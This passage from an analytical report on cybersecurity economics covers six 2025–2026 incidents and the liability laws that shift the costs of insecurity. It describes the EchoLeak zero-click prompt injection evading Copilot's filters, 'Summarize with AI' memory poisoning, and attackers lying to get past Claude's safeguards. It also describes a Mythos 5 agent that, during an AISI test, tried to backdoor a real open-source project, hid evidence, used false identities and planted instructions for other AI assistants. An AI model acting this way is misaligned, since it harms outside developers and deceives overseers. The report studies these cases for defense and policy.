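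Odlyzko's inference from firms' behaviour is also questionable. Firms may ignore cheap precautions because security is unimportant, or because breaches mainly hurt people outside the firm. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a firm that bears a quarter of the loss from a breach sensibly spends less than half of what would be best for society. Its spending reflects only its own losses, so it can't be used to measure what its customers lose. Odlyzko himself says that companies that lost large databases of personal data now see that they invested too little in security.

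Schneier accepts that the argument describes the past well but worries that it will stop being true as computers gain physical abilities. He writes that automation and autonomy will make computer security a matter of life and death, not only of data. An attacker who takes over a car can cause a collision, which nobody can reverse the way a bank reverses a false payment.

Decades without a digital catastrophe are weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. If the probability were the same each year and independent of other years, thirty years without a catastrophe would rule out a yearly risk above about 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. It would not rule out 5%, because at that rate there is still about a one in five chance of thirty years without a catastrophe. A 5% yearly risk would mean a 40% chance of at least one in the next ten years. The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful,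 because attackers' tools and reliance on computers are both changing.

AI weakens some of the obstacles to attack that Odlyzko relied on. In 2010 he pointed out that attackers have limited resources and that many weaknesses had been known for a long time but never exploited. The PHP problem was such a weakness until a model showed how dangerous it was. Cheap agents can now search for others continuously. But criminals still have to turn stolen data into money, and the current frameworks are easy to detect.

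Odlyzko's remedy of slowing things down would still work against a faster attacker. A bank can hold the first payment to a new account for a day, and a firm can phone a supplier before accepting changed bank details. But people adopt AI agents largely to avoid such delays. A user who lets an agent pay every invoice as soon as it arrives saves time but loses one of the checks that made insecure systems tolerable.

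## Six incidents examined closely

Surveys and attack counts rarely show which protection was missing, who could have supplied it or who paid for the damage. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 have public records detailed enough to answer some of these questions. They range from an attack that stopped a carmaker's factories to an AI model that tried to tamper with a stranger's software without an attacker directing it.

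### Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers

In late August 2025 attackers broke into the computer systems of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The company shut down its IT and production stopped worldwide, including at its British plants in Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton (Wells, 2025, Reinsurance News). The halt lasted about five weeks before JLR restarted its factories in phases. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loosely organised hacking group.

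The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents by severity, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* gives the centre's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The estimate includes lost business, the emergency response, rebuilding IT systems and disruption to suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Wells notes that the cost could be higher if the attack also affected the computers that run factory machinery. Other analysts estimated losses of about £50 million a week during the shutdown, or only £250 million over five weeks. Much of the difference presumably comes from the slow recovery and other companies' losses.

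The loss estimates do not show how the attackers got in, so we cannot tell from them whether a patch or a stricter password procedure would have stopped the attack. But the length of the shutdown shows that JLR had no way to keep building cars or restart quickly after losing its IT. Only JLR could have created one, for example by separating factory systems from office systems and rehearsing a recovery.

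NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), a newsletter for car dealers, reports that the attackers targeted JLR alone, but thousands of suppliers and dealerships lost money. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that JLR bears over half the cost. That leaves less than £950 million of the £1.9 billion for everyone else, or under £190,000 per organisation on average. Losses vary widely around that average, because a small firm that makes parts only for JLR can lose its entire income for five weeks.

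These losses to others are an externality. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a firm that bore half the loss would spend about £47,000 on security instead of the socially best £70,000. But JLR also stood to lose roughly £1 billion itself. If the yearly chance of such an attack was 1%, preparing for it was worth up to £10 million a year to JLR, even ignoring everyone else's losses. If JLR prepared too little, it may have underestimated the danger as well as disregarded the losses to others.

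During the shutdown, the British government announced a £1.5 billion loan guarantee to help JLR support its suppliers. teiss' *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover costs company £1.9 billion* (2025) calls this a government loan, but explains that the state would repay most of the money only if JLR defaulted. The loan goes to JLR, so suppliers benefit only if JLR pays them.

Such support could encourage companies to prepare less, because people take less care when someone else will cover their losses. Economists call this moral hazard. The effect on JLR itself is probably small, because the company still has to repay the loan and bear its own losses. If there were a 2% chance that JLR would default and taxpayers would lose the whole £1.5 billion, their expected loss would be £30 million, about 3% of what the attack cost JLR.

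The guarantee may do more to change what others expect. Banks may lend to a large, poorly protected manufacturer on easier terms if they think the state will step in, and suppliers may keep smaller cash reserves. A small company could hardly count on the same help. The government could reduce the problem by requiring companies to meet security standards before they qualify. We can't tell from a single rescue how strong the effect is. To measure it, researchers would have to compare later security spending at companies that could expect a rescue and companies that couldn't.

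### EchoLeak: a flaw found before any known theft

JLR's suppliers noticed the harm as soon as orders stopped, but customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot had no practical way to notice a flaw that exposed their data for months in 2025. Copilot is an assistant for office work that searches a user's emails and documents to answer questions.

Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending a single email. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The attack, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, was a prompt injection that required no click. The attacker would send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along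 with confidential material, follow the instructions and send some of the material to the attacker.

Microsoft had protections against this. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past several of them in turn, including a program that screens for injected instructions and a filter that removes certain links. If three filters each independently stopped 90% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 would get through all three. But an attacker who knows the filters can write one message that passes them all, so adding filters can improve security much less than this calculation suggests.

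Copilot lacked a firm limit on what it could send out after reading a stranger's email. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen other products. All of them depended on the "lethal trifecta" that Willison warns against. The underlying weakness was familiar enough for Microsoft to have anticipated it, although EchoLeak may have been the first zero-click AI vulnerability, as Aim Labs described it.

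Customers could do little about the flaw because they could not inspect or repair Copilot. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that even the default settings left them exposed. But Microsoft runs Copilot as an online service, so it could fix the product without waiting for each customer to install a patch. In October 2026, owners of websites that ran unsupported versions of PHP had no one to make such a fix for them.

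The known losses were the time researchers spent finding the flaw and Microsoft spent fixing it. Microsoft says nobody took customer data, which is reassuring but not proof, because a successful attack would have left the employee with an unremarkable email and no reason to report a theft. EchoLeak shows that a widely used assistant could leak data to a stranger despite several defences, but not how often criminals use such attacks. It also partly supports the sceptics, because outside researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before any known harm.

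### Poisoned recommendations

In the next case, ordinary companies planted text to attract customers. Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, published in February 2026, describes websites with a button labelled "Summarize with AI". When visitors click it, their own AI assistant opens with a prewritten request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

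If the assistant stores this instruction, the visitor still gets the expected summary and may never learn that anything was stored. Weeks later they might ask for a good accountant, and the stored instruction could steer the answer towards the company. One click can therefore affect many later conversations. If 1,000 people's assistants stored the instruction and each person asked five relevant questions over the next year, the company could influence 5,000 answers.

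Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, as well as free tools for creating them. The OECD incident record *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as more than 50, apparently a confusion with the number of prompts. It notes that the industries include health and finance, where a biased recommendation could do more harm than one about restaurants. CSO Online's *Companies are using 'Summarize with AI' to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) describes the practice as currently legal and spreading among legitimate businesses.

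The poisoned button changes the assistant's record of what its own user wants. A marketing department might compare this with search engine optimisation, but a company that designs its website to appear higher in search results is competing for a place in a ranking that the search engine produces. Most users would probably delete the note if they saw it, so planting it is manipulation in the sense used here. It also damages the assistant's integrity, although nobody has broken into anything.

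The makers of AI assistants are best placed to prevent these attacks. An assistant could show the user the whole request before acting on it and ask for permission before saving anything from a link. Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant* (2026) reports that Microsoft has introduced filters for such prompts and controls over Copilot's memory. Users can check what their assistant has stored, but they have little reason to unless they suspect something.

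Users get worse advice, and honest competitors lose sales. Nobody has measured either harm. Microsoft's count of prompts shows that companies tried to influence people, but not how many visitors clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or how many purchases it changed. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot had much more influence when it argued for sponsored books than when it only displayed them first. The effect of a stored note may depend on whether it only moves a company up a list or also leads the assistant to argue for it.

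This is the clearest case so far of subtle manipulation aimed at ordinary users, and it didn't require a skilled attacker or a secretive state. The companies were identifiable, and Microsoft could read their instructions. A company that paid for less visible influence, for example over a model's training, would be much harder to catch.

### Two intrusions that used AI

Attackers can also use AI to break in. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers posed as a security firm carrying out defensive tests, then used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of them.

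Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* summarises Anthropic's finding that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. This figure depends on what one counts. If an intrusion takes 1,000 steps and people perform 100 of them, the model has done 90% of the work by number of steps, even if the people chose the victims and decided what to steal. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but could see much less of what they did without it.

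In its full report, Anthropic also says that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented results, so the attackers had to check its work. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had not published technical traces that would let others verify the account. Publishing it advertised Claude's abilities but also revealed that spies had misused Claude, so Anthropic's incentives don't show whether the account is accurate.

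The attackers in this campaign got past Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were and why they were asking, and they also got through the defences of some targets. Anthropic could improve Claude's safeguards, but only the targets could improve their own defences. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic later banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and improved its detection. Anthropic could do this because it controlled the service the attackers depended on.

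Defenders had no such single point of control in the attack on the European Commission a year later. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later, but told the public only on 19 November, after Politico reported it. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, the disruption lasted about ten days. For several days staff could not use Sysper, the system for pay information, leave and timesheets. The system for reimbursing medical expenses was also disrupted. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, so its response may have caused some of the disruption.

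Politico first reported that CERT-EU, the team that handles cyber emergencies for EU institutions, had identified the tool as Artex. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* traces Artex to a developer who released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests. The developer later stopped publishing the code, but copies were already circulating, and the security company Censys found about 1,500 installations on the internet. Nobody can withdraw all these copies. Attackers can also connect Artex to different language models, so a ban by one AI company need not stop an attack.

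The Commission has said less than Anthropic about how much work the AI did. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the incident "an AI generated cyber campaign", according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "was done with AI tools", which would be true even if people had made every important decision. So the case shows that attackers used AI in a disruptive attack on a major institution, but not that AI ran the attack or that the attack would have failed without AI.

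The damage is unclear too. Regnier said the investigation had found no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which doesn't rule out a breach affecting some of them. The people known to be affected are employees and the officials who had to restore the systems. The Commission has not said which weakness the attackers used, so outsiders can't tell which protection was missing. It had some warning that its systems were a target. TechCentral.ie's *Hunt for European Commission HR systems hackers continues* describes two earlier breaches in 2026, one of which led to the theft of almost 92 gigabytes of data.

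### Mythos 5 and an attack nobody ordered

In the last case, an AI model chose its own target. In July 2026 AISI, the British institute behind the Zero Energy range, was testing how well several models could break into simulated company networks. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to selected organisations for security work. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

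One Mythos 5 agent failed to solve its task the intended way and searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a public software project whose name matched a theme of the simulated network. The project had nothing to do with AISI, but the agent planned to tamper with it, hoping an automatic update would carry the change into the simulation. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes the next 34 hours.

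1. The agent proposed a change that combined a genuine bug fix with hidden malicious code.
2. A bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious.
3. The agent denied this, altered its earlier submission to hide the evidence and used a second account to vouch for the change.
4. It also planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants, and sent files to the project's maintainers under false names.
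5. The maintainer rejected the change.

If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have compromised other developers and anyone who later downloaded the program. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The institute had run the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't support a fair comparison of the two models, because AISI has not shown that it tested them under the same conditions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

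Several protections were missing, and AISI could have supplied most of them. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, had not limited which websites they could reach, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But agents sometimes went beyond the rules even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI was not alone, since Scientific American noted that recent tests of AI agents had exposed gaps in their monitoring and containment.

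AISI later investigated why the model had behaved this way in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although it usually answered correctly when asked separately whether this would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

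Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. It often justified the attack by asserting, on inadequate grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the unsound arguments the researchers recorded favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

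They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, which included the newer Claude models, did so in at most 1% of runs. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that researchers were testing their conduct, so their apparent improvement may be partly due to recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools were returning invented results. It may have treated the whole exercise as a game.

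Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one Anthropic monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

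Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other cases as serious. This suggests that such incidents were rare, but most of those models presumably had no internet access and so could not have caused one. A better estimate of how often they occur would count only the runs in which a model could have reached an outside system.

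The case shows why protecting integrity takes more than keeping intruders out. Nobody had broken into AISI or hijacked the model, so a defence that only looked for intruders on AISI's network would have found none. Yet the agent tried to alter software that it had no right to alter, and it submitted the change through the channel that any volunteer programmer would use. To prevent this, AISI needed to restrict and watch a system it had chosen to run. AISI (2026) has since said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

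### What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | What was damaged or at risk | Who could most directly have prevented it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover | Availability | JLR | About £1.9 billion |
| EchoLeak | Confidentiality | Microsoft | Research and repairs |
| Poisoned recommendations | Integrity | Makers of AI assistants | Unmeasured |
| Espionage campaign | Confidentiality | The targets and Anthropic | Unpublished |
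| European Commission | Availability, perhaps confidentiality | The Commission | About ten days of disruption |
| Mythos 5 | Integrity | AISI | Time spent on defence and investigation |

In each case, some of the people exposed to harm could not control the protection they depended on. For example, a parts maker could not redesign JLR's recovery plan, and an office worker could not repair Copilot. This is easier to accept when one organisation can fix the problem for everyone, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, than when thousands of copies of a tool are in circulation.

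AI played no known part in the costliest case. Sceptics can reasonably conclude that ordinary recovery plans deserve at least as much attention as new kinds of AI attack. But the known cost of the AI cases is low partly because of who happened to be looking. Aim Labs examined Copilot before any known thief did, and a bystander chose to read Mythos 5's code.

The cases also differ in how likely people would be to notice a repeat. If another car factory stopped, it would be obvious within a day, but a user might mistake another poisoned recommendation for good advice, and it would become publicly known only if someone inspected the assistant's memory.

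## What happened when law moved the cost of insecurity

The parts makers that lost income when Jaguar Land Rover stopped production had no say in how it protected its computers. The law can decide who bears such losses. If bad incentives cause insecurity, organisations that control security should improve it once they have to pay for its failures. Researchers have tested this idea on cash-machine fraud, identity theft and payments to fraudsters. Newer European rules go further, but they are too recent to judge.

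### Cash machines

In the United States, a customer denied making a withdrawal, bank experts said she must have made it, and the court believed her. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove fraud by the customer. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks there grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

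In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson explains how denying liability made British banks worse at security. When customers complained about withdrawals they had not made, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them. The banks kept no central records of complaints, so they could not look for patterns of fraud. Bank employees who stole cards and PINs tended to use them near the victim's home. The banks took the location as a sign that the customer had been careless, so thefts by their own staff made them more confident in their systems.

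The American rule encouraged false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. In Britain, a minister said in June 1992 that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. A lawsuit by hundreds of customers pushed the admitted rate up in stages to one in 34,000, about 44 times the minister's figure. Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000.

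Anderson was advising the customers in that lawsuit and relied on interviews, victims' statements and published work, not on matched fraud rates. The four countries also differed in ways other than their refund rules. In many countries organised criminals ignored cash machines for years, and losses jumped once they took an interest. Liability also affects how much fraud is recorded, because a bank that rejects a complaint does not record a fraud. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how liability changes a bank's behaviour than of how much fraud liability prevents.

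### Telling people that their data has leaked

American breach-notification laws put a lighter burden on companies. A company that loses personal data must tell the people affected, which costs money and can damage its reputation. They can then watch their accounts or block new credit in their name. These laws took effect at different times across the 50 states, between 2003 and 2018, which allows a comparison that Anderson could not make.

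State data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%, according to the published version of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). The study used victims' reports to the Federal Trade Commission from every state for each half-year from 2002 to 2009. It compared the change in reports after a state adopted a law with the change over the same period in states without one, controlling for income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud and laws on credit reports. A working version estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. An earlier analysis, covering 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

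The study's summary describes the 6.1% drop as a drop in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the researchers measured all reported identity theft. They could hardly isolate the thefts caused by breaches, since 56% of victims in one survey did not know how the thief had obtained their details. The highest estimate the researchers cite is that breaches caused 35% of identity theft. If that is correct and the laws affected only those thefts, a 6.1% drop in the total would mean that thefts caused by breaches fell by about 17%.

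The comparison would be distorted if states passed these laws because identity theft was already rising, but Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. Their estimate may be too low, because a new law can lead more victims to report the crime, and a national company that must warn its customers in California may improve security for customers everywhere. But when the researchers measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. They also found that stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones.

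The modest effect is plausible given how people and companies reacted to breaches. The data broker ChoicePoint offered free credit monitoring to the 163,000 people it notified of a breach, but fewer than 10% used it. The retailer TJX reported $178 million in costs from a breach of 47 million customer records, yet a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

Later work suggests that the details of a law matter. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states where identity theft had followed a similar path before the provision was adopted.

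| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must also notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| Notification rules also cover encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | About 3–5% fewer |
| Victims may sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Company must give notice even if it judges the risk to be low | About 5% more |

A regulator can investigate a company, but a customer who receives a letter can do little about the company's security. The increase in the last row could mean that people learn to ignore frequent warnings, or that more warnings lead more people to report thefts.

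Researchers still disagree about whether breach notification laws work. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled". Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, lists reasons the laws may fail, including weak incentives to invest and the difficulty of telling which business partners protect data well.

### Making banks repay people who were tricked

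Britain has since tested a much stronger incentive. In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send money from their own bank account, for example by posing as a builder who is owed a deposit. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Repayment depended largely on the victim's bank. Firms that had joined a voluntary code repaid 68% of their customers' losses that year, and most others repaid far less.

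Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were not cautious enough, but neither exception applies if vulnerability made it harder for the customer to protect themselves. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

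*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), commissioned by the regulator, compares the first year with April to December 2023. It leaves out the months in between, when firms were already preparing. After seasonal adjustment, it finds that the value of scams was about 21% lower, a drop of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million of payments fell from £181 to £116, so a fall in payments does not explain the result.

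The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation has no control group and relies on differences between firms. Few firms had paid anything when a fraudster used one of their accounts to receive money, so the new rule gave nearly all of them a reason to look for such accounts. Firms outside the voluntary code also faced new costs when their own customers sent money to fraudsters. As the theory predicts, these firms reported more new investment in controls than code members did. One said the expected refunds had led its chief executive to review its controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

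Fraud also fell most at the firms that stood to lose the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by no more than 23%, and some did not cut it at all.

This pattern supports the incentive explanation but does not prove it. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period often have less in the next even if nobody acts, and firms with poor controls can make easy improvements that others made years ago. A service that checks whether the account name matches the intended recipient also expanded to more firms in October 2023 and again in October 2024, the month the refund rule began. Frontier Economics expects this to have had little effect overall, because the largest banks had used the service since 2020 and it already covered around 90% of transactions. But the firms that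 joined late may include some of those where fraud fell most.

The evaluation could not fully measure long-running frauds either. To compare periods fairly, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. The banking trade body UK Finance, which counts claims when banks close them, recorded an increase in 2025. Frontier Economics attributes this mainly to old investment scams that were only then coming to light. This is plausible, but confirming it will require later data.

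Some of the fraud may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. After several stable years, losses to scams involving payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Whether the rule was worth its cost depends largely on how much of this rise the rule caused.

| Estimated yearly effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scam losses | £73 million gained |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention and administration | £44–56 million lost |
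| Fall in scams not yet reported, if they follow the same trend | £18 million gained |
| Rise in scams abroad, if the rule caused all of it | £39 million lost |
| Net effect | From £4 million lost to £8 million gained |

Without the two assumptions in the middle of the table, the net gain is £17 million to £29 million. The table leaves out the refunds because they move losses from victims to firms without changing the total. It also leaves out victims' distress. The benefit would be larger if fraud would otherwise have grown.

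The PSR (2026) reports no sign that people became significantly less cautious, although critics had worried that expecting a refund would make them so. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% because the customer was lying. But some firms say the caution standard is hard to apply, and only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025. People who don't know about the refunds can't become careless because of them, so the question will need re-examining if awareness grows.

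Victims now recover more of their money, though the share depends on which losses are counted. Frontier Economics finds that firms repaid 65% of all scam losses after the change, up from 54%. The PSR reports that firms returned 88%, or £316 million, over 18 months. That implies total losses of about £359 million, whereas Frontier Economics' estimate of £350 million a year implies about £525 million over 18 months, so the PSR must be counting a narrower group of claims. The PSR also attributes the whole £73 million fall to the policy, which is a stronger claim than the evaluation makes.

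Publishing banks' fraud figures had less effect than making banks pay. Since October 2023 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has published how much fraud the largest banking groups handle and how much they refund. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with others, but few said this had led them to invest, and banks that ranked badly did not clearly lose customers. This fits the weak results for basic breach notices and suggests that a security ranking alone may not change what buyers do.

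Because banks share the cost of refunds equally, each saves only half of the refundable losses it prevents, so it may skip some checks that would be worth their cost to society. Many scams begin on social media or over the phone, but social media and telephone companies pay no part of the refunds and gain nothing directly from preventing scams. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* includes a formal consultation on the policy, planned for December 2026.

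### Europe's new duties for makers of digital products

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act now places security duties on manufacturers of most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including foreign companies that sell in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists an early warning due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification due within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

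According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the 24-hour reporting period starts once a prompt first assessment shows with sufficient certainty that someone is exploiting a flaw in the company's product. A company has not yet become aware of the exploitation if a customer's warning sits unread over a weekend when nobody is on duty, but it may already be late if someone notices the warning on Friday afternoon and leaves it until Monday.

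The full duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, check the components they buy and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that the duty to report continues after support ends, when the manufacturer no longer has a duty to fix the product. A manufacturer may therefore have to tell the authorities that attackers are exploiting an old product it doesn't have to repair. Similarly, most PHP websites were running versions that no longer received official fixes when attackers targeted those versions in October 2026.

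The act generally doesn't cover services that run entirely in the cloud, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It does cover remote processing if a product needs it to work and the manufacturer is responsible for it. So the act could cover an AI assistant sold as a phone app that relies on its maker's servers, but not a similar one available only through a website.

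Early counts of reports will not show whether the act works. Recorded breaches rose in America after the notification laws because companies had to disclose them, and reports under the act will probably rise for the same reason. A better test would compare products covered by the act with similar cloud services outside it, before and after 2027. The comparison would be imperfect because a cloud provider can update its service for everyone at once.

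Fines go to the state, not to victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to prove negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. A product can count as defective if the maker fails to provide a necessary security update, and a hacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the maker owes the victim.

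The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or the losses of businesses. It works through national laws, which member states have until 9 December to pass. If a country is late, victims there generally cannot use the directive itself against a private company. The laws will also differ. For example, countries can choose whether a maker escapes liability when nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time.

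### Britain and the United States

British policy relies more on regulating important services and on voluntary standards for software. Jones notes in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before the House of Lords in autumn 2026. As introduced, the bill would extend existing security rules for essential services to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. A law in force since April 2024 sets basic requirements for connected consumer devices, such as a ban on easily guessed default passwords. The government has also published codes of practice for software and AI developers in general, who can ignore them without penalty.

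In the United States, the Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, but Congress did not pass such a law while Biden was in office. In June 2025, President Trump dropped a plan to require federal suppliers to submit proof that they had developed their software securely. Federal law requires health organisations, listed companies and operators of critical infrastructure to disclose certain incidents. But for most damage from insecure software, victims depend on state law and on contracts that the vendor usually wrote.

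These differences could allow a comparison later. If the European rules improve products, companies that sell the same version everywhere will bring the improvements to Britain and America too. Customers there would benefit, but the effect of the rules would be harder to measure, as happened with the breach-notification laws.

### Who would pay for a hijacked AI agent

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to pay the week's bills. A prompt injection in a fraudster's email causes the agent to send the fraudster £3,000 without asking the user. The fraudster owes the money back, but users in this position will rarely find them. The laws above would treat the loss as follows.

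| Law | Who would have to pay the user |
|---|---|
| British reimbursement rule | The two banks, if the fraudster deceived the user into authorising the payment. It is unclear what happens if only the agent was deceived. |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nobody, although the agent's maker could face a fine for neglecting its duties. |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody, because the loss is purely financial. |
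| American breach-notification laws | Nobody, unless the incident also exposes personal data and a state lets victims sue over the breach. |
| British bill and codes of practice | Nobody. |

If the user had seen a convincing invoice and approved the payment, the British rule would probably cover them. If the agent acted alone, the user might rely on the older rules for unauthorised payments, which generally require the bank to refund the customer. But the bank could argue that the user had authorised the agent to make payments, or had been grossly negligent in giving it access. American banks could make a similar argument, because the federal refund rule generally does not cover payments by someone the customer gave access to. The law on cash machines settled whether to believe the customer or the bank about what happened, but with an agent, both may agree on what happened and still disagree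 about whether the customer authorised it.

Whether the maker of a hijacked AI agent has to pay under the Product Liability Directive depends on the type of damage. The maker could owe compensation for family photographs the agent permanently deleted, or for injuries caused by a burglar after the agent unlocked the front door. A business whose agent leaked its customer list could not use the directive to claim for lost sales or lost data. It would have to rely on its contract with the AI provider, which may limit the provider's liability to a small amount.

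Claims based on fault are harder still, because one company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third connected it to the bank. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that nobody can sue the AI system itself, and that its independence makes it hard to show that any person intended or foresaw the harm. They propose that courts treat how the system operated, including its safety design, as evidence of whether the people behind it took enough care.

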